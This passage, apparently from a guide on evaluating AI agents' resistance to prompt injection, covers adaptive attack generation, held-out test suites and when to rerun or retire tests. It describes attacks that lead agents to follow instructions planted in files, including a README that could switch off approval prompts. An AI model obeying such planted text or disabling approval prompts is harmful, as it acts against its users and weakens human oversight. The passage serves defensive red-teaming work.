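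### Generating new attacks and training on them

OpenAI built its own adaptive attacker to test its browser agent, Atlas. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator before committing to it, and the simulator returns the target agent's full reasoning and actions. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who don't see that reasoning. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for fixes to the surrounding safeguards.

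This approach avoids a weakness that Nasr and colleagues identify in defences such as MetaSecAlign, that they learn only from attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image recognition, training made models robust only when software kept searching for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

The results published so far are hard to judge. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and that every Atlas user had received a retrained model. It gave no attack success rate from before or after the retraining. OpenAI's follow-up, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 became "highly robust" to prompt injection through the use of an attacker trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI concedes that this attacker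 has had less training on images and multi-turn attacks. Kurakin and colleagues tested no OpenAI model, so their work can't confirm the claim. Like David C, OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

A developer of a small agent host can't retrain the model but can generate attacks with AutoDojo. It is public, needs only six rounds per target and can start from a recorded injection such as Ana's README. The developer could run it before each release and add any attacks that succeed to the fixed suite.

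If an automated attack search finds nothing, the attacker itself should be tested, because a broken attacker would also find nothing. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, describes runs in which the attacker never received a signal it could learn from, and correctly does not count them as evidence of robustness. Running the attacker on an older model that it should beat shows whether it works.

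### Training on the suite

If a developer has trained a model on a suite's attacks, a low score may show only that the model recognises those attacks. Similarly, a filter phrase or host instruction written to stop one README lowers the score for that README, but perhaps for nothing else. The guardrail rules that AIR generates after an incident also need testing on tasks other than those that produced them.

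Developers usually hold back part of the test suite to measure how the model handles attacks it has not seen. They never train on that part or write rules from it, and they show it to few people. They should split the suite by incident or attack method, because if rewordings of the same README attack appear in both parts, the held-out version is no longer new to the model. If the retrained model follows the attacker in none of 300 runs on the open part and in 12 of 300 on the held-out part, the held-out rate of 4% is the better estimate for unseen attacks, though an attacker who adapts could succeed more often.

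Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. Once a failure on a held-out test leads to a fix, that test has become part of the design process, so it should move to the open part and a new test should replace it. Choosing among candidate models with the held-out tests also makes them less reliable. If a developer tests five models at the gate, each with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

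To balance secrecy against usefulness, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had beaten only an open model, withheld most of the others and gave participating labs the attacks on their own models. Those attacks help the labs repair their models, but a lab's later score on them could partly reflect training on them. The more lasting solution is the group's plan to hold new competitions every quarter with new scenarios.

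### Model updates and retired tests

Any change to what the model reads or how it runs can change the attack success rate and make the old figure invalid.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model or new weights | All model tests, including the harmless tasks |
| Thinking before answering switched on or off | All model tests |
| New host instructions or tool descriptions | Every model test whose prompt includes them |
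| New plugin code, same description and output | Code tests only |
| Stronger model available to attackers | The search for new attacks |

Changing the model can greatly change how often attacks succeed. On the same competition attacks, the success rate was 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Against Kimi K2, it was 35% without the thinking step and 30% with it. An operator who uses a model through a name such as "latest" may get new weights without notice, so the host should request a fixed version and move to the next one only after it passes the gate.

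When money is short, the best tests to keep are attacks that have succeeded against a robust model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus.

A developer may retire a model test once the code makes the harmful action impossible, a code test confirms this, and another model test uses similar planted text. On host 4.2.1, Ana's README can no longer turn off approval prompts. The test that uses it still measures whether the model follows instructions in a stranger's file, so the developer should change the README to request something the agent's permissions allow, such as sending a message.

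A long series of clean results is a weaker reason to retire a test, because a future model may lose the current model's resistance to the attack. The developer can instead cut the test to 59 runs per release, which is enough to notice if the attack starts working 5% of the time again. Even a retired test should stay in the archive with its stand-ins and planted text, since the original log will probably be gone by the time anyone needs the test.
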